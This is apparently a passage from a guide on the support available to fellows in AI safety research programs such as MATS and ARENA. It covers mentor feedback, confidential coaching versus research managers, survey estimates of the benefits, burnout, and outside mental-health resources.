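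Impostor feelings can also reflect a real lack of skill. The ARBOx engineer was behind in PyTorch and linear algebra, so reassurance would have been the wrong help. Afterwards the engineer worked through ARENA's introductory material alone and slowly, and concluded that engineering would suit them better than research. In other cases supervision is the problem. One fellow in the winter 2023–24 MATS cohort had a remote mentor who, in the last few weeks, met them once a week for 20 to 30 minutes and gave almost no help with the project between meetings.

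The best way to tell these apart is to get a specific assessment from the mentor. A mentor who is asked "Am I doing well?" is likely to give a polite yes, so it is better to show them a piece of work and ask what is weakest about it, what they would expect from a fellow at this stage, and what would have to change for it to support an extension application. Predicting the mentor's answers in writing beforehand makes it harder to explain those answers away later.

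| Likely problem | What points to it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Impostor feelings | The mentor praises something specific and the fellow finds a reason to dismiss it | Keep a record of the feedback, and talk to peers about the feeling |
| A skill gap | The mentor or a partner names something the fellow can't do yet | Set aside time to learn it, or divide the work differently |
| Poor supervision | The mentor knows little about the work, or can't say what they expect | Ask for longer meetings or a second adviser |
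| Exclusion | The doubt follows how particular people behave, and others have noticed it too | Take it to program staff, and don't treat it as a confidence problem |

More than one of these can be true. A fellow may also hesitate to ask a mentor who has a say in the extension. In that case, a teaching assistant, a research manager or a more experienced fellow can give a first opinion on the work. It helps to ask in the first few weeks, when not knowing something is least surprising and there is still time to learn it.

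## What do coaches, research managers and community managers do, and does it help?

Mentors can only help with problems they know about. MATS acknowledged that fellows can feel discouraged from revealing problems because mentors help decide who continues and sometimes assess fellows for outside funders. A fellow who has barely slept for two weeks may tell the mentor only that the experiments are running slowly.

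In 2023, MATS gave fellows coaches who kept their conversations confidential from mentors. Since then it has relied mainly on research managers, who talk to both fellows and mentors.

### Confidential coaching

In summer 2023, MATS had five coaches, called Scholar Support, for its 60 fellows, and 49 fellows chose to use them. The coaches helped with research plans, career decisions, productivity and communication, mostly problems that about an hour of coaching a week could fix. They did not tell mentors what they heard from fellows.

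A separate Community Manager dealt with conflicts, gave emotional support and referred people to mental health services. MATS wanted to keep these conversations away from anyone who evaluated fellows, which it called "air-gapping". It considered this separation essential for fellows to ask for help when they needed it.

The drawback is that mentors learn nothing, even about problems that many fellows share. A reader of MATS's report on that summer suggested telling mentors, for example, how many fellows were depressed without naming them. That could work for a cohort of 60, but in a stream of three or four fellows the mentor could probably guess who they were.

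### The change to research managers

MATS found other gaps. Two fellows with the same mentor could have different coaches, so nobody noticed if both had the same difficulty with that mentor. Coaches rarely met mentors and did not always know what the mentors wanted from a project.

In autumn 2023, MATS tried a different arrangement with one mentor, Ethan Perez. A staff member met each of Perez's fellows every week and asked them:

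- how the project was going
- what was holding it up most
- how much computing they were using and whether they needed more
- whether they had any feedback for Perez

The meetings were mandatory. The staff member condensed the answers into a weekly report for Perez, who said the notes gave him almost all the value of his own one-to-one check-ins. MATS made research management its main form of support for the winter 2023–24 cohort and planned to have managers share summaries with mentors if the fellow agreed.

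Some mentors learned things through research managers that they would otherwise have missed. One switched from group to individual meetings after fellows asked for this through their research manager. Another said the manager noticed small doubts and dissatisfactions that the mentor would have caught much later or not at all. Regular meetings also mean fellows don't have to ask for help or worry about how asking will look.

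But a fellow who knows that notes go to the mentor may tell their manager less. MATS does not appear to have measured this. Some fellows still confided in their managers, and one valued being able to "safely talk with" somebody about dilemmas and confusions. Fellows who held back, though, are unlikely to have said so in a MATS survey.

Telling a mentor about a research problem is probably worth it, because a stuck experiment usually gets worse if the mentor doesn't know about it. It is less worthwhile for personal problems. A mentor may need to know that a fellow needs a lighter week, but rarely that the reason was a panic attack.

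### Who does what now

According to MATS (2026), every fellow now works with the research management team, and MATS tells applicants that most mentors also meet a research manager weekly. The role has also moved closer to the research. MATS's *Research Manager* job description includes giving feedback on papers and sometimes joining a research team in a supporting role. ERA, a fellowship on existential risk, also paired mentors with research managers in 2023.

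*About my Job*, by a research manager who worked in London in 2025, describes weekly meetings of about 30 minutes, plus roughly an hour of follow-up per fellow. The meetings covered well-being as well as progress. The manager removed sensitive details from the notes before sending them to mentors, and discussed difficult cases with London colleagues without naming the people involved.

Another London research manager, in *What I like about MATS and research management*, separates the roles more sharply, with mentors discussing only the research and the manager helping with everything else, including conflicts, career plans and, often, sleep. The manager's contact with fellows also lets MATS track their engagement, so other MATS staff may learn what a fellow tells the manager even if the mentor never does.

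A team led by Jana Guraziu, MATS's Community Lead, is now responsible for community health. Roisin Morrison is the Community Manager at MATS UK. The advert for the London post, summarized in *Community Manager, London*, described it as that office's first community position.

MATS's *Community Manager (Berkeley)* (2026), a job advert from September, lists one-to-one meetings, emotional support and help finding other resources. MATS is looking for two to five years' experience across fields such as counselling, coaching and people management, so a Community Manager is not necessarily a clinician. The Community Manager handles confidential information but also works with research managers when needed, and the advert does not specify what stays between the fellow and the Community Manager.

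### What fellows thought the support was worth

MATS asked fellows to estimate how many extra productive hours they gained from each service. For coaching and research management, it also asked how large a grant they would have valued equally. The answers come from two past cohorts, and the staff and program have changed since.

| Service | Cohort | Median extra hours | Mean extra hours | Total extra hours | Median value |
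|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scholar Support | Summer 2023, 8 weeks | 8 | 22 | 658 | $750 |
| Research management | Winter 2023–24, 10 weeks | 10 | 21 | about 1,200 | $1,000 |
| Community Manager | Summer 2023, 8 weeks | 0 | – | 202 | – |
| Community Manager | Winter 2023–24, 10 weeks | 0 | – | 170 | – |

The median gain was one hour a week each from coaching and research management. Coaching took about an hour a week, and MATS did not tell fellows whether to subtract meeting time. If they didn't, the typical fellow roughly broke even on coaching. Research managers' meetings took half an hour in London in 2025. If they were that short elsewhere, the typical fellow may have come out slightly ahead on research management.

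Hours may be the wrong measure of how much research management helps. The median fellow in winter 2023–24 also said that it had helped them accomplish 10% more. Over ten 40-hour weeks, that is equivalent to 40 hours, four times the gain they reported in hours. Some of the difference could come from managers talking fellows out of pointless experiments, which helps them get more done without working longer. Fellows may also be bad at estimating what would have happened without the meetings.

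The means are much higher than the medians because some fellows benefited far more than others. The total and mean for Scholar Support imply that 30 people answered. Half of them gained 8 hours or less, so the other half must have gained at least 36 hours on average, or four and a half hours a week. The people with these large gains may have been stuck.

The dollar figures are even more uneven. Fellows valued Scholar Support at $3,705 on average, but one fellow answered $40,000 and confirmed that this was not a typo. If the same 30 people answered this question, the mean without that fellow would be about $2,450.

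Fellows were equally likely to recommend Scholar Support and research management, at 7.9 out of 10, so the loss of strict confidentiality did not noticeably lower the average rating. But it is hard to say which model worked better, because fellows had chosen to use Scholar Support, whereas most had a research manager by default. A few fellows could also have needed more privacy without noticeably changing the average.

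Only 7% of fellows said their mentor probably or certainly would have stepped in and provided better support than the research manager. Mentors also valued research management, at a median of $3,000. This was three times the fellows' figure, although MATS noted that mentors may earn more and value their time more highly. Mentors' main criticism was that managers lacked research experience, and 40% of mentors with a manager wanted them to have more.

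Research managers seem to matter more once the main program ends. MATS found them more helpful in the 2024 extension than before, largely because mentors were less involved and fellows had to work more independently. But some junior fellows didn't know how to use a manager, and MATS concluded that managers should sometimes give more explicit guidance.

In a later recruitment post for MATS, senior research manager Daniel Filan gave a higher figure, writing that fellows on average estimate they get 18% more done because of research management. With about six fellows per manager, that would be like adding one more fellow. Filan called it plausible, but not obvious, that the estimates can be taken at face value. One former fellow commented that their productivity and future outcomes had improved by more than 100%.

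Alumni emphasize this support less when they look back. MATS surveyed 123 of them in the third quarter of 2025 and asked what had made the program useful. Thirteen credited one-to-one support from staff, 32 credited better skills, and 21 credited a mentor's reference. Successful alumni were probably more likely to respond, and they may have needed the least support.

None of these surveys had a comparison group. They show that fellows liked the support and believed it helped, which is weaker evidence than a difference in output or burnout between fellows with and without it.

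### The Community Manager

Most fellows had no serious problem for the Community Manager to solve, so a median gain of zero hours does not show that the role failed. In summer 2023, around 15% of fellows, or about nine people, accounted for most of the meetings. The following winter, 67% of fellows met the Community Manager just once.

The median fellow reported a 2% improvement in mental health from this support in the first cohort and a 5% improvement in well-being in the second. It is unclear what a 5% improvement in well-being means. MATS's summer results exclude one fellow who reported a 1,000% improvement. In the written comments, which are more useful, some fellows said the support helped them substantially when they felt overwhelmed, and others who had barely used it were glad it was there.

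### Burnout and rest

In winter 2023–24, MATS also held a workshop on preventing and managing burnout. Rocket Drew, the main author of MATS's report on the cohort, led it. Three fellows praised the workshop or its materials in their comments, but MATS did not measure burnout before and after.

Several fellows described staff noticing a problem that the fellows themselves had missed or ignored. The Community Manager saw that one fellow was overworked and told them to take a break. A research manager kept asking another fellow what exactly was slowing them down, until the fellow realized they were almost constantly short of sleep. A third said talking to their research manager had kept them from becoming more burned out.

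A research manager may also be able to free up time for a fellow to rest by helping the fellow and mentor agree on a smaller project. *MATS 9 retrospective and advice*, by the fellow from early 2026, compares research managers to life coaches who specialize in research and says they represent MATS in many matters between fellows and mentors.

### Support at bootcamps

Bootcamp participants have less reason to hide problems, since no mentor decides whether they continue. They mostly need someone to help when they get stuck. ARENA's sixth round had a program lead, an operations lead, a head teaching assistant and four rotating assistants for 27 participants. One participant wrote that they wouldn't have made it through without their peers and the assistants. Another liked that the assistants were relaxed and patient, and that sometimes just explaining a problem to one of them was enough.

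ARENA did not list anyone whose main job was well-being. Participants can raise concerns on the daily feedback form, but staff also use the form to pair people, so they presumably know who wrote what. That is fine for a complaint about the lectures, but someone who finds their partner intimidating may prefer to tell a person they trust.

A bootcamp in Finland had fewer staff. It taught ARENA's material remotely for five weeks, followed by a week in person. One of its two organizers found several participants very stressed and saw them relax after a short chat. Sometimes the organizer also cut their workload so that they would not quit. One-to-one conversations still missed things, so halfway through the organizers added a weekly survey for the whole group. The organizers also regretted not holding regular social events from the start, because participants never got to know each other well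 and rarely worked together.

The two organizers were also under strain. Both had other commitments and only about a month to prepare. The one who taught paid for computing out of his own pocket during the course. When the prepaid balance ran out one night in the project week, several participants lost experiments and some data. A program that depends on one or two people for support needs a backup for when they are overloaded.

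### Help from outside the program

Rethink Wellbeing runs peer-led groups based on cognitive behavioral therapy, which teaches people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. Grant funding made the groups free, and in 2026 the organization planned to prioritize people in AI safety in its next round. Its operations lead said that results from earlier groups suggest a potential gain of 4 to 8 productive hours a week.

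That is four to eight times what the median MATS fellow reported from coaching. But it is the organization's own estimate, and people who sign up for such a group probably have more to gain than the average fellow, so it is not a reliable forecast for a whole cohort.

Some people may not seek help even when they could find it. In nearly five years of professional work, one coach had received only about a dozen inquiries from the effective altruism community outside conferences, even though a directory for that community listed 80 providers. Other people look for a therapist who understands the field and can't find one. Programs could keep a short list of providers with space for new clients and share it before anyone is in trouble.

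Medicine has better evidence on coaching. In *Effect of a Professional Coaching Intervention on the Well-being and Distress of Physicians* (2019), Dyrbye and colleagues randomly assigned 88 doctors either to six sessions with a professional coach or to a control group. After five months, the share with high emotional exhaustion had fallen by 19.5 percentage points among the coached doctors and risen by 9.8 points in the control group. The groups did not differ significantly in detachment or job satisfaction.

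The doctors were volunteers with established careers, so the result may not carry over to fellows. But it makes it plausible that a few hours of coaching can reduce exhaustion. Coaching may do less for someone who has stopped caring about the work.

### How to use the support

The best time to talk to support staff is in the first two weeks, before anything has gone wrong. A bad month is easier to discuss with someone who already knows what the fellow's normal week looks like. In a 12-week program, a fellow who waits until week eight also has little time left to change the project or how they work with their mentor.

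Managers can help more when fellows bring one concrete problem. "I've spent four days on this bug and haven't told my mentor" can lead to a plan for the next meeting, while "I'm behind" gives a manager little to work with. Fellows who don't know what to ask for can start with the four questions from the Perez pilot. The answer to what is holding them up may be sleep, a conflict or something at home.

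Before sharing anything sensitive, fellows should ask what the staff member writes down, who sees it, and whether it can affect the decision about their extension. They can also ask to read the notes before the mentor gets them. A research manager is usually the right person for a stuck project, and the Community Manager for a personal problem or a conflict. If the concern is about MATS itself, the choice of feedback form matters, because all staff can read one form and only the two executive directors can read another.

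Coaching does not replace medical care. A fellow whose low mood, anxiety or poor sleep lasts more than about two weeks, or makes ordinary tasks hard, should see a doctor or therapist, and anyone having thoughts of suicide needs emergency help immediately. Fellows moving abroad for a program should check before they leave what their insurance covers and whether their current therapist can keep treating them while they are away.
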